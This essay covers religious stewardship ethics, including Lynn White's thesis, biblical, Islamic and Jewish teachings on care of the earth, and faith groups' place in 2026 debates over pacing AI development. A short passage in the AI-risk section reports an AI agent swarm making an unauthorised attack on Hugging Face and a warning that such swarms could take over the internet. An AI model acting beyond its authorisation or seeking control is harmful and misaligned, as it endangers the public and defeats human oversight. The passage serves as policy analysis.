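# Religious stewardship ethics and faith-based coalitions on AI risk

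## What stewardship means and what is being asked of it

Stewardship is the religious idea that human beings manage the world on behalf of God, who owns it and will hold them accountable for it. Jews, Christians and Muslims all have versions of this idea. In English-speaking churches, the word long referred mostly to giving and handling money. It became a common name for the care of nature only in the later twentieth century, after critics had begun to blame Christianity for industrial societies' damage to the earth. Since 2025, religious leaders have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV did so in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, and evangelical leaders and interfaith groups have drawn on related ideas.

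### Stewardship and dominion

Stewardship involves an owner, a steward, something entrusted, instructions and a final account. For example, a woman who takes a job abroad for a year might leave her house, her garden and some money for repairs with a neighbour. She is the owner and the neighbour is the steward. Her written instructions are to water the vegetables, mend what breaks and let nobody smoke indoors. When she returns, she calls the neighbour to account by walking through the rooms and asking for the receipts.

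The arrangement depends on an owner, instructions and an account to give. With no owner, the neighbour could sell the place. With no instructions, the neighbour would decide everything by personal taste, and with no account to give, the woman could rely only on the neighbour's goodwill. In the religious version, God is the owner, and the steward is humanity as a whole or, in some tellings, a particular people, church or ruler. The instructions come from scripture and tradition. The account is given at a final judgement, though many believers also expect a people to answer for its conduct within history.

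Stewardship involves more than leaving things alone. The woman would be annoyed to find her vegetable beds bare because her neighbour was afraid of planting the wrong seeds. A page of instructions can't cover every case, either. Suppose a man down the road starts breaking into empty houses. The neighbour may spend some of the repair money on locks, and probably should. But the neighbour could also build a high fence that the owner never wanted, and use the break-ins to justify each new expense. Much of the disagreement over stewardship and AI is similarly about how far a threat justifies going beyond the owner's instructions.

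Believers who sincerely invoke stewardship can also disagree about what God has entrusted, and to whom. Someone who thinks God gave the living world into the care of all humanity will ask whether a new technology endangers it. Someone who counts human inventiveness among the things entrusted may think it neglectful to leave a powerful tool undeveloped. A believer who thinks first of the safety of one nation will want to know who else is building the tool.

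Dominion, the older term, is the rule over other creatures that God gives the first humans in Genesis 1:28, where, in the King James translation, he tells them to "subdue" the earth and "have dominion" over its animals. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in a garden "to dress it and to keep it." Dominion is a power, while stewardship is a set of terms on which somebody holds power, so a person can believe in both. Readers disagree about whether those terms apply to dominion. Some take the first verse as a licence to use nature as people please, which in effect gives them a steward's power without instructions or a duty to account for its use. The historian Lynn White argued in 1967 that Western Christian beliefs about humans and nature were a root cause of ecological damage. Other readers use the second verse to interpret the first, and find in dominion a duty of care.

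### Catastrophic AI risk and the proposals of 2026

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, by accident, through misuse or through the system's own conduct. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a framework to lawmakers with a more practical list of risks. Quartz (2026) reported that it covered biological weapons, hacking attacks on essential services such as power and water, the loss of human control over AI, and the use of AI to speed up its own development. The last, usually called recursive self-improvement, is dangerous mainly because it makes the others harder to prevent. If AI models do most of the work of building better models, each generation can arrive sooner than the one before, and people may lose the ability to understand or correct what they have made.

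Loss of control is the least familiar item on the list. *AI takeover*, an article by the British journalist Milla Ling-Davies in Evangelicals Now, describes how a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) launched an unauthorised attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned afterwards that within a year a more capable swarm with similar flaws could hypothetically take over the internet and cause a financial catastrophe. The Christian scientists Ling-Davies interviewed disagreed about how seriously to take such warnings. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence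 is inevitable a myth. Wyatt's position matters for policy because a person can hold it and still want strict rules.

The rules under discussion in late 2026 were mostly called pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging the development of the most capable AI systems so that safeguards can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguished this from a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, perhaps in a worse position. Pacing means choosing a speed and going faster or slower as security allows, though Leicht added that nobody yet knew how to put it into operation. The term became common largely through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to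 slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described as tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By late September close to 1,400 people had signed, according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*.

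Amodei went further. He called publicly for a slowdown in September, and on November 30 he outlined legislation to enforce one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside the laboratories. The government could block a release or even a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, judged that the testing and blocking powers together came close to requiring a licence to train. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals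 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Some critics thought this too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed most of the plan, which was the best-known proposal of the year. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The estimate comes from the group's own model and is very uncertain, but it suggests that the plan would gain months when Lifland thinks the problem needs many years. His group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China.

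The opposite complaint came from David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that a small company with many custom models can't absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators the way a giant with one family of models can. The strength of this argument depends on which models and companies a law covers. The framework that Anthropic published in June applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A law with those thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up. Safety advocates respond that small models which anyone can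 download and alter carry their own dangers. If they are right, exempting small developers would leave a gap in the law.

By December none of this had become law. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. A week earlier Trump had told the United Nations that he planned to encourage the technology, "not rein it in." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but, as Parekh noted, any bill still needs the president's signature. Without a veto-proof majority, a pacing law therefore needs support from people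 a Republican president listens to.

### Why religious groups matter, and the pull of the race

Campaigners look to churches partly because they reach so many people. In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey, about six in ten American adults called themselves Christian, and about a third of all adults said they attended religious services at least monthly. Few other organisations meet so many people in person so often, or have a speaker those people already trust. Churches also have members in both parties. White evangelicals vote mostly Republican, Black Protestants vote mostly Democratic, and Catholics divide between the two, so a cause that all three took up would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

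Religious leaders can also speak about AI without a commercial stake in the answer, and this matters when many people doubt the motives of the companies. Sacks is not alone in his suspicion. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, told Ling-Davies that he was "a little cynical" about a sudden enthusiasm for caution among firms whose investments looked shaky. A pastor who says the same things as Amodei has no shares to protect. (The separation isn't perfect: one of the two Catholic experts whom Christian interviewed in September, and who called the alarms "reasonable," runs a company that makes an AI system for Catholics.)

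None of this amounts to a voting bloc. Membership figures include people who seldom attend, and those who do attend often disagree with their clergy. A bishop can sign a letter in a minute, but a congregation that keeps calling its senator after the party has told it to stop has to care about the issue more than it cares about many others. Several faith groups now work on AI, but their existence alone doesn't show that they could apply that kind of pressure.

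Religious voters would not necessarily push for restraint either. Many American believers are also patriots who distrust China's government, and competitive nationalism is the strongest rival to pacing for their loyalty. Competitive nationalism is the view that one's own nation must lead in a technology because a rival's lead would be worse than the risks of haste. It has three marks in a speech or sermon: the speaker names a rival, judges the rival's victory to be worse than anything that might go wrong through haste, and makes restraint conditional on winning, so that safeguards are welcome only once the lead is secure or if they do not reduce it.

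A position must have all three marks to count as competitive nationalism, because many people who want to limit AI also worry about China. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and gave this as a reason against stopping altogether. His position has the first mark and, as far as a full pause goes, the second. It lacks the third because he wants binding limits on American laboratories while the race is still on, together with export controls and safety talks with Beijing. Lifland's group comes closer to the third mark than one might expect from advocates of a pause. If negotiations fail and China's leaders seem set on racing, it would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Its plan treats the condition as a fallback, whereas competitive nationalism starts from it.

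People can also oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to competition with a rival. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs concerns small American companies, and would stand even if China had no AI industry. So would his remark, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic." A believer could accept both points without thinking that God has given America a race to win. The distinction matters when reading religious texts on AI because they often combine enthusiasm for technology, dislike of regulation and fear of China.

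One view is that stewardship language can build lasting religious support for policy against catastrophic AI risk, because people who hold the world in trust have no right to gamble with it. A competing view is that it mainly strengthens the case for winning a national AI race, because people who believe God has entrusted power to their nation will think they have a duty to keep that power out of worse hands.

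## The view that Christian doctrine licensed the exploitation of nature

Lynn White was a historian of medieval technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a lifelong Presbyterian. In December 1966 he gave a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* published it the following March as "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis." White argued that Western Christianity had taught people to treat nature as theirs to use, and that modern science and technology grew out of that teaching. Scholars call this the Lynn White thesis. Much of what theologians have since written about stewardship began as a reply to it.

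### White's argument

White thought that people had damaged nature before Christianity, and he opened with older cases, such as the hunters whose fires may have made the world's great grasslands. The scale of modern damage alarmed him, and he traced it to around 1850, when Western Europeans and North Americans joined science to technology. Until then, science had mostly been speculative work by aristocrats, and technology practical work by the lower classes. Together they gave humanity powers that White thought were out of control. Both had medieval roots. By 1000, Western Europeans were using water power for more than milling grain, and in the late eleventh century they began translating Greek and Arabic science into Latin. White therefore looked for the cause of the modern damage in medieval beliefs.

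White starts from the premise that how people treat nature depends on how they see their own place in it, which they learn from religion. *Reading Beyond Roots* (Riley, 2016), a study of White's papers and lesser-known writings, traces the idea to a journey White made to Ceylon in 1926, when he was nineteen. Labourers cutting roads through the jungle for the tea trade had left cones of red earth standing here and there in the roadway. These were snakes' nests, and the workmen, who were Buddhists, thought a snake had a right to its house for as long as it wanted to stay. Many of the officials seemed to be Scots, and it struck White that Presbyterian workmen would have been harder on the snakes. He saw the significance of this only later, after reading Max Weber, the German sociologist who linked the rise of capitalism to Calvinist belief.

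White wrote that Christianity inherited from Judaism a story in which God creates the world in stages and makes man in his own image. In White's reading, Adam's naming of the animals shows his rule over them, and everything else in creation exists to serve human purposes. White called Christianity, especially in its Western form, "the most anthropocentric religion the world has seen."

White also argued that Christianity, by ending belief in nature spirits, let people use nature without worrying about its feelings. Pagans in antiquity believed that every spring, hill and tree had its own guardian spirit, and anyone who wanted to fell a tree or dam a brook had to placate its guardian first. The cult of saints did not replace these guardians, because a saint is wholly human and lives in heaven.

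To show that Western technology developed within these beliefs, White began with farming. The old plough, which two oxen could pull, only scratched the soil. By the late seventh century some northern peasants were using a much heavier one, with a knife to cut the furrow, a share to slice under the turf and a curved board to turn it over. It needed eight oxen. No peasant owned eight, so neighbours pooled their animals and, White thought, at first shared out the ploughed strips according to what each had contributed. Land holdings came to depend on how much a machine could till instead of on a family's needs. White thought this was when man stopped being part of nature and began to exploit it. He found the same attitude in Frankish calendars from shortly before 830, which showed men ploughing, harvesting, chopping down trees and butchering pigs, where older calendars had shown the months as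 passive human figures.

The Byzantine Empire was a problem for White's argument because it was as Christian as the West but, in his view, produced no marked technical innovation after the late seventh century. He attributed the difference to styles of piety. Greek Christians thought of sin as blindness and salvation as clear thinking, so their saints contemplated, while Latin Christians thought of sin as wrongdoing and salvation as right conduct, so their saints acted. Greek theologians also read nature as a set of symbols, whereas by the thirteenth century Latin friars such as Roger Bacon were working out the optics of the rainbow, hoping to understand God's mind by learning how his creation operates. White noted that major scientists continued to give religious reasons for their work until Newton's time.

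White concluded that, if his argument was right, Christianity "bears a huge burden of guilt." He thought that "post-Christians" kept the old attitudes toward nature, along with a faith in perpetual progress that even Communists shared.

### Problems with the medieval evidence

The plough is the weakest part of the case. Attfield (2009), in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, compared White's essay with his 1962 book, *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, and found much of the evidence against the essay in the book. Pliny had described a plough of this kind in Roman Italy. Slavs, who were probably pagans, were using heavy ploughs before 568. In the book, White credits Viking invaders, some of them also pagan, with bringing the heavy plough to England two or three centuries after the supposed revolution. The new plough also did not reliably change how people held land. Farmers in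 Syria and Sardinia had strip fields with the old plough, and farmers in Mexico before the Spanish conquest had open fields with no plough at all. Attfield also doubts that a peasant with two oxen was ever "part of nature" in a way that a peasant with eight was not. The move from hunting and gathering to farming was surely a bigger break, and it came long before Christianity.

He is equally sceptical about the calendars. Greeks and Romans had already divided the year into months, and people who depend on the seasons can hardly see themselves as masters of nature. A calendar picture of a man killing a pig in the usual month for slaughter may show only that people ate pork.

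A better test of White's claim is how medieval Christians read Genesis 1:28, the verse that seems to support it most, which commands humans to subdue the earth. Attfield reports the findings of Jeremy Cohen, who wrote the one extensive history of the verse's interpretation. Ancient and medieval readers took it mainly as an assurance of God's commitment to humanity and as a statement about creatures who are both earthly and heavenly, and conquering nature was secondary. This counts heavily against White, because medieval people were clearing land and building mills but seldom used this obvious text to justify the work.

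White's thesis would be better supported if it started around 1600 rather than with the plough. *Lynn White Revisited* (Meganck, 2012) quotes the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, who complained that people's veneration for nature was "a discouraging impediment to the empire of man" over lesser creatures. White made nearly the same point about pagan spirits, but Boyle approved of that empire. Descartes, in the same century, wrote of men as masters and owners of nature. A thesis that started then would still have to compete with explanations based on the other changes in Europe at the time.

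Greek and Latin Christians shared the creation story, the belief that God made man in his image and the rejection of pagan spirits. If only the Latins went on to transform nature, those shared doctrines can't be enough to explain it. White's explanation therefore depends mainly on Western activism, the conviction that salvation lies in doing things. A church that corrected its teaching on creation but kept its activism might then treat nature much as it did before.

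### Cause or justification

Whitney (1993) made the most searching criticism of this view in *Lynn White, Ecotheology, and History*. She argued that religious values are not independent of the political, economic and social conditions that sustain them, and that medieval religion more likely justified technical innovation than caused it. For example, an abbey short of workers might build a watermill, and its abbot might explain the mill as a service to God. A historian who had only the abbot's letters would conclude that the abbey built it out of piety. Attfield, who sets out Whitney's case at length, notes that she cites the French historian Jacques Le Goff's remark that people in the Middle Ages could reflect consciously on a subject only through religion.

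White admitted in the essay that historians can't easily tell whether people are giving their real reasons or merely acceptable ones. He argued that scientists had given religious reasons so consistently, over so many centuries, that they must have meant them. But if religion was the only respectable language of explanation, they would have given such reasons consistently whether or not they meant them. The story of the snakes has a similar weakness, since White was comparing Buddhists he had seen with Presbyterians he had imagined. By 1978, according to Whitney, he was writing that the reasons for the medieval growth of technology were "by no means clear."

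Whitney also objected to the thesis's political implications. She argued that if personal values are to blame, the remedy is to change them, and large corporations and international agencies can carry on as before. She thought White's theological critics had made the same mistake, because they disputed his account of Christian values without asking whether values were the main cause.

A further difficulty for this view is that non-Christian societies also damaged nature, and White supplied some of the examples himself. The Romans cut down forests to build ships for their wars with Carthage, although on White's account they believed that every tree had a guardian spirit. Riley describes a 1962 talk in which White discussed an ancient Greek poem in praise of the watermill, whose author was delighted that the water nymphs now did the grinding and people could sleep late. White used the poem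 to show how real the nymphs were to the poet, but it also shows that a person could believe in nymphs and still be glad to use their labor.

None of this refutes a claim about modern damage, which depends on modern powers, but it does weaken White's claim that pagan belief had been a strong restraint. White wrote in 1973 that "no sensible person" could trace all ecological damage to religious attitudes. Riley defends him by arguing that he took from Weber a view of history in which ideas and material conditions affect each other, and religion is often important but never strictly necessary. That seems fair to White's work as a whole. But the 1967 essay, which is the text people actually read, contains little about economics or institutions beyond a remark that democratic revolutions helped bring scientists and craftsmen together, so the charge that it tells a single-cause story is justified.

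Attfield accepts most of Whitney's criticism while keeping part of White's approach. He agrees that solutions must be economic and political, but he thinks beliefs help cause ecological problems and help move people to solve them. A law against pollution needs legislators who want it and voters who will bear the cost, and their beliefs about nature partly determine whether they will. Attfield also recalls the historian P. H. Sawyer's objection to White's earlier theory that the stirrup transformed medieval warfare. Sawyer argued that the stirrup made new methods possible but not inevitable. Christian doctrine may similarly have given permission to people who already had reasons to clear the forest, and withdrawing that permission might make some of them hesitate.

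### How the essay shaped its own opposition

Meganck points out that Weber and others had connected Christianity with the growth of technology before White did, and had mostly seen this as progress. White associated it with pollution and guilt, when the public was just beginning to worry about oil spills and pesticides. Riley cites a 1980 bibliography that already listed 185 publications bearing on White's essay, 36 of them under a heading for defences of the Judeo-Christian tradition.

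Jenkins (2009), in *After Lynn White*, argues that White's essay shaped two academic fields, environmental ethics and the study of religion and ecology, because so many people argued with it. A theologian might reply that Christianity is less human-centred than White supposed, or that a human-centred faith need not lead to exploitation. In either case, the theologian assumes that environmental problems come from a worldview and that a better one would solve them. Scholars therefore began sorting religious positions on a scale from human-centred to nature-centred, with stewardship towards the human-centred end.

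Jenkins shows that this habit can hide the importance of work such as a 1987 report by the United Church of Christ, an American Protestant denomination, on the siting of toxic waste near minority communities. The report led churches and policymakers to treat pollution as a matter of racial justice, and shamed the large environmental organisations into changing their priorities. The campaign looks timid by the standard scholars took from White, because its concern was for human beings, but its political results made it among the most important things American Christians had done about the environment. Critics in environmental ethics similarly complain that long debates over whether nature has value in itself drew philosophers away from farming, public health and city planning.

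Jenkins also raises the possibility that White had the order backwards, and that people's ideas about nature come from what they do. A congregation that starts by fighting a waste dump may then look to scripture for reasons and develop a new theology of creation. Jenkins does not adopt this as a general rule. In his view, communities draw on their worldviews as they respond to particular problems, so belief still matters even though it does not prompt the response.

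### What White wanted instead

White wanted to rethink Christianity, though many readers have taken him for its enemy and some of his admirers abandoned the faith because of his essay. He wrote that more science and technology would not end the crisis "until we find a new religion, or rethink our old one." He admired Zen Buddhism but doubted that it could take root in the West. His model was Saint Francis of Assisi, who spoke of Brother Ant and Sister Fire and, according to legend, talked a fierce wolf into repentance. White thought Francis had tried and failed to depose man from his monarchy over creation, and proposed him as a patron saint for ecologists. Whitney questions how radical this was, since medievalists have found a long Christian tradition of appreciating nature as God's work, in which Francis was one figure among many. If so, White underestimated how much of his remedy the church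 already had.

He spent much of the next fifteen years developing the idea, mostly in places that few of his critics read. In an essay of 1978, which Riley quotes at length, White wrote that scripture supports any of three attitudes to nature:

- Dominion, in which man rules absolutely over the rest of creation.
- Trusteeship, his usual word for stewardship.
- A "democracy of all God's creatures," in which man is one comrade among many, and each creature praises God in its own way.

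He based his idea of a democracy of creatures on Psalm 96, where the trees rejoice before the Lord, and on a passage in the Greek version of Daniel that calls on stars, frost, whales and mountains to praise God. He admitted that Christians had seldom read these texts this way, and called them "recessive genes" that new circumstances might bring out.

White was never satisfied with the idea of trusteeship. Two months after his essay appeared, *Science* printed a letter from a reader who proposed that Christians see themselves as stewards, and White replied that this was more like enlightened despotism. In 1978 he gave a fuller, theological reason. He had studied under Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote about human sinfulness, and he did not believe that people could be impartial judges in a case that concerned themselves. "Mankind cannot be trusted to be trustee for the rest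 of nature," he wrote. He argued that when human interests clash with those of lilies or sparrows, the trustee will recall that God cares more for people and will decide in favour of people. White was equally suspicious of arguments that we should protect nature because damaging it will hurt us. He thought people would drop such a rule as soon as the expected harm failed to appear.

White's alternative, a democracy of creatures, still needs somebody to decide between competing claims. White held that a coyote has a right to dig a den and kill to eat, and that farmers may defend their crops against locusts but should not try to exterminate them. He was even uneasy about eradicating the smallpox virus, though he granted that from the human standpoint the case for it was beyond debate. In each example a human weighs the claims and sets the limits, much as a trustee would. White never explained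 how the democracy would avoid this, and instead offered a change of attitude in whoever does the weighing.

In the late 1970s, Lynn White said he was amused by how fast the churches had replaced dominion with trusteeship, and he predicted that they would before long adopt the idea of a democracy of creatures. English-speaking churches have not done so on any large scale.

### What the thesis predicts about believers

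No experiment can show whether Europe's forests would have lasted longer if Europe had kept its pre-Christian religions. But if religious belief affects how people treat nature, researchers should be able to find the connection among people alive today, using surveys and experiments.

The simplest prediction from White's argument is that Christians will care less about the environment than people outside the biblical traditions. The argument also implies that concern should fall as belief in human mastery over nature rises. Two members of the same church should therefore differ over a new dam if only one of them thinks God made nature for human use. If the Western outlook matters as much as White believed, the effect should be stronger among Catholics and Protestants than among Orthodox Christians.

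His remark about post-Christians makes the thesis hard to test by comparing churchgoers with atheists. If American atheists have inherited the same attitudes as American churchgoers, the thesis would be consistent with a survey that found no difference between them, and also with one that found a difference. If no result could count against the thesis, it isn't worth much. A fairer test would compare believers who hold different doctrines.

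If, as Whitney's criticism suggests, people mostly adopt the doctrine that suits what they already want, the gap between the two women should shrink or disappear once researchers allow for their politics, income and education. Experiments can go further by testing whether a religious message about nature changes people's views or conduct. White's remedy depends on such a change, because he thought people would act differently if they saw their place in creation differently.

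If his doubts about trusteeship are justified, we would also expect stewards to favour protecting nature when it requires little sacrifice, and to find good religious reasons to favour themselves when it requires a lot.

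## The view that scripture commands care of the earth

White expected human trustees to decide in their own favour whenever their interests clashed with those of other creatures. Defenders of stewardship reply that he described trustees accountable to no one, whereas human stewards must answer to God and so do not have final authority. Christians base this argument mainly on a few passages in Genesis and Leviticus, and Muslims and Jews make related arguments from their own texts and laws.

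### The argument from Genesis and Leviticus

The hardest text to reconcile with this view is the command in Genesis 1:28 to subdue the earth. The Hebrew verb is forceful, and elsewhere in the Bible it describes armies conquering territory. In *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis (2015) argued that the verse has to be read together with Genesis 2:15, the command to "till and keep" the garden. Tilling means cultivating, ploughing or working, and keeping means caring, protecting, overseeing and preserving. A community may therefore take what it needs to live on, but it must also protect the earth and keep it fruitful for later generations.

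The Hebrew supports this view. The verb for tilling can also mean to serve, and Cain uses the verb for keeping when he asks whether he is his brother's keeper. Genesis 1 also limits human dominion over animals. In the verse after the grant of dominion, God gives humans plants to eat, and he permits them to eat animals only after the flood, eight chapters later.

Nothing in Genesis says that the command to keep the garden (2:15) governs the grant of dominion over the earth (1:28). Most scholars think the two verses come from different writers, and a reader who wanted permission to exploit the earth could treat the garden as a special case. The argument for care therefore needs support from the texts about God's ownership of the earth.

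In Leviticus 25 God tells the Israelites that nobody may sell land permanently, "for the land is mine; for you are strangers and sojourners with me." Under this law, every fiftieth year was a jubilee, when land went back to the family that had first held it. A buyer paid for the harvests left before the jubilee, so the price fell as it approached. Pope Francis concludes that God "rejects every claim to absolute ownership."

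The same chapter requires a sabbath for the land. Every seventh year the Israelites were not to sow, and each household lived on what grew by itself. Francis groups this with similar rules that required harvesters to leave the edges of their fields for the poor and for foreigners, gave oxen and donkeys rest on the seventh day, and required anyone who found a bird's nest to let the mother go.

Leviticus 25 rests the whole country's land in the same year, which makes more sense as an acknowledgement of God's ownership than as good farming. A fallow year does restore the soil, but a prudent farmer would rest his fields in turn. The law was also frightening, and the chapter includes the farmers' question about what they will eat. God promises them a crop in the sixth year large enough to last. In the next chapter he warns that if they disobey he will scatter them abroad, and the land will have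 its missed sabbaths while they are gone. Historians can't say how widely anyone kept this law, but as doctrine it is the best evidence for the stewardship reading. It requires people to stop a profitable activity on a fixed date, at some apparent risk to themselves, because the land isn't theirs.

Hitzhusen (2007), in *Judeo-Christian theology and the environment*, responds to the frequent criticism that Christians who expect Christ to return soon have no reason to conserve anything. He points out that the New Testament passages on the end times call for vigilance, and that in Matthew 24 the returning master punishes a servant who has abused his position. He also quotes the Kentucky farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who called the reading of Genesis as a licence to exploit the earth "extremely unintelligent" and thought that virtually all the rest of the Bible contradicted it.

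### Schaeffer and Francis answer White

One of the first evangelicals to reply to White was Francis Schaeffer, an American who taught young Christian intellectuals in the Swiss Alps. His book *Pollution and the Death of Man* came out in 1970 with White's essay printed in the back. According to the academic blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, Schaeffer accepted the charge that Christians had treated creation badly, and held that man was nature's steward and not its master. He described a Christian community that faced a group of bohemians, whom he called pagans, across a ravine. The pagans' land looked beautiful from the Christian side, but when he crossed and looked back at the Christians' land, he "saw ugliness." He thought the Christians were failing to live by their own religion, and he spent much of the book criticising paganism.

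Schaeffer's reply blames the people who ignore the doctrine, not the doctrine itself. This is plausible, but if good conduct counts as obedience and bad conduct as disobedience, no amount of pollution by Christians could show that the doctrine was at fault.

Francis conceded more, admitting that Christians had at times held the licence reading, though he called it incorrect. He also said the church had often presented its view of humanity badly, handing on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world" that made protecting nature look like a concern of the faint-hearted. He wrote that dominion properly means "responsible stewardship." He agreed with White that other creatures have value of their own in God's eyes, and like White he admired Saint Francis, whose name he had taken as pope.

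But he rejected White's idea that all creatures are equal. He argued that people will not feel responsible for the world unless they recognise that they have knowledge, will and freedom that other creatures lack. Someone who thinks humans are one animal among many has no more reason than any other animal to protect other species.

Francis put much of the blame for the damage on what he called the technocratic paradigm, an idea that owes a good deal to the twentieth-century theologian Romano Guardini. The paradigm is the habit of treating everything as formless material to control and reshape. Scientists have good reasons to work this way in a laboratory, but Francis objected that the method has become a model for everything else. Businesses accept each technical advance for profit without asking much about harm, and people come to believe that any increase in power is progress. Usefulness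 and security are then the only limits left, and both usually favour more power.

In discussing genetically modified crops, Francis granted that nobody had conclusively proved them harmful to people, and that they had brought economic growth to some regions. But he also saw land passing to a few owners after their introduction, and small farmers becoming temporary labourers. If firms sold infertile seed, farmers would have to buy from them again every year. Testing only whether the grain was safe to eat would miss these effects. Francis held that technology is never neutral, because it shapes how people live, often to suit the powerful. He feared what would happen if a small part of humanity held the power it gives.

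Francis was not hostile to technology. He praised medicine, engineering and even skyscrapers, and wrote that "we do need to slow down and look at reality in a different way." The weak point is his account of how to do this. He says that using technology as a mere instrument is now inconceivable, but a few paragraphs later he says that people have the freedom to limit and direct it. His main examples of escape are small, such as cooperatives that choose cleaner methods. But his account of the paradigm partly answers Whitney's objection that theologians blamed values and ignored institutions, because he found the paradigm at work in finance, politics and land ownership. Researchers have also tested whether the encyclical changed what Catholics think.

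### Trusteeship in Islam

The closest Islamic ideas are *khilafa*, the position of a person whom God holds responsible on the earth, and *amana*, a trust. A person in this position is a *khalifa*, the source of the English word "caliph." *Al-Mizan* (Llewellyn and Khalid 2024) is the fullest recent treatment. It is a covenant on the environment that the two men drafted with other Muslim scholars after the UN's environment programme brought them together. More than 300 Islamic institutions and other partners received the first draft for comment.

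In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth, and they ask why he would choose a creature who will spread corruption and shed blood. He answers that he knows what they do not. In another passage, he offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which are afraid and refuse it. Humans accept, and the verse calls them "unjust and ignorant." Llewellyn and Khalid follow the usual interpretation, in which the trust is moral accountability to God for one's beliefs, intentions and actions. In this view, each person is a shepherd who must answer for every atom's weight of good and harm.

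This is close to the Christian idea, but the covenant deliberately avoids the word "steward" on the grounds that it suggests somebody managing property for an absent landlord, whereas a *khalifa* does much of the job by not interfering with natural processes that God has already set in good order. The covenant also rejects the common translation of *khalifa* as God's viceroy. It notes that the Qur'an never speaks of a *khalifa* of God, and it calls the idea of a viceroy charged with ruling or managing the earth a "false and dangerous misreading." When God makes David a *khalifa*, he tells him to judge justly between people. Llewellyn and Khalid conclude that humans have to protect the earth mainly from themselves.

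Islamic versions of this view also give other creatures a higher standing than many Christian versions do. In one saying of Muhammad, an ant stings a prophet, who has the whole anthill burned, and God rebukes him for destroying a community that was praising its creator.

The drafters admit that Muslims fiercely dispute the meaning of *khalifa*. They also chose a word for "covenant" that does not imply a binding treaty, because they had no authority to make one for all Muslims. Their document shows what a broad group of scholars could agree on and is not a ruling.

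### The Jewish rule against needless destruction

The best-known Jewish rule about waste, *bal tashchit* ("do not destroy"), comes from the law of war. Deuteronomy 20:19 forbids an army besieging a town to cut down its fruit trees. In the translation used by Yeshivat Har Etzion, a Jewish seminary, the verse includes the question "is the tree of the field a human being."

The rabbis did not read Deuteronomy 20:19 as a total ban on felling fruit trees during a siege. The medieval commentator Nachmanides explains that, in their opinion, soldiers may fell even a fruit tree to build siege works, though they should use barren trees first. He says that God forbids armies to ruin the countryside needlessly in the hope of winning the war, and that they should instead trust God to deliver the city.

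Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, extended the rule far beyond sieges in his code of Jewish law, the *Mishneh Torah*. Anyone who breaks utensils, tears clothes, wrecks a building, stops up a spring or ruins food "with a destructive intent" breaks the commandment. He set a penalty of lashes for felling a fruit tree with that intent, and a lesser beating for the rest. But an owner may cut down a fruit tree that damages other people's fields or whose wood would fetch a high price, and may cut down a barren tree even without need. The rule protects an olive tree only while it bears at least a quarter of a *kav* of olives, less than a litre. A later code in Sefaria's *Do Not Destroy*, a collection of Jewish texts, extends the rule to anything that people can use, including money. Another text in the collection explains that the rule trains the soul to love what is good.

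*Bal tashchit* differs from stewardship in that it regulates acts and gives humanity no special office. People can obey it, for example by not smashing plates, whether or not they are fit to manage the earth. A court can also enforce it, unlike a duty of "responsible stewardship." But because it forbids only waste, a logger who can sell the timber at a good price rarely breaks it. It is most demanding in a siege, the case for which it was written, because a besieging army can always claim necessity and the law makes it show that felling the trees serves the siege.

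### Preserving and making fruitful

In Genesis, God puts the man in the garden to till it and to keep it. A steward has to do both, because a garden that is only kept goes unploughed and one that is only tilled eventually wears out. Francis thought the two compatible. He wrote that developing the world "in a prudent way is the best way of caring for it," because people then bring out a potential that God has put there. Llewellyn and Khalid similarly say that gratitude for God's blessings includes maintaining and increasing them. They quote Muhammad's advice that anyone holding a palm shoot when the last hour comes should plant it.

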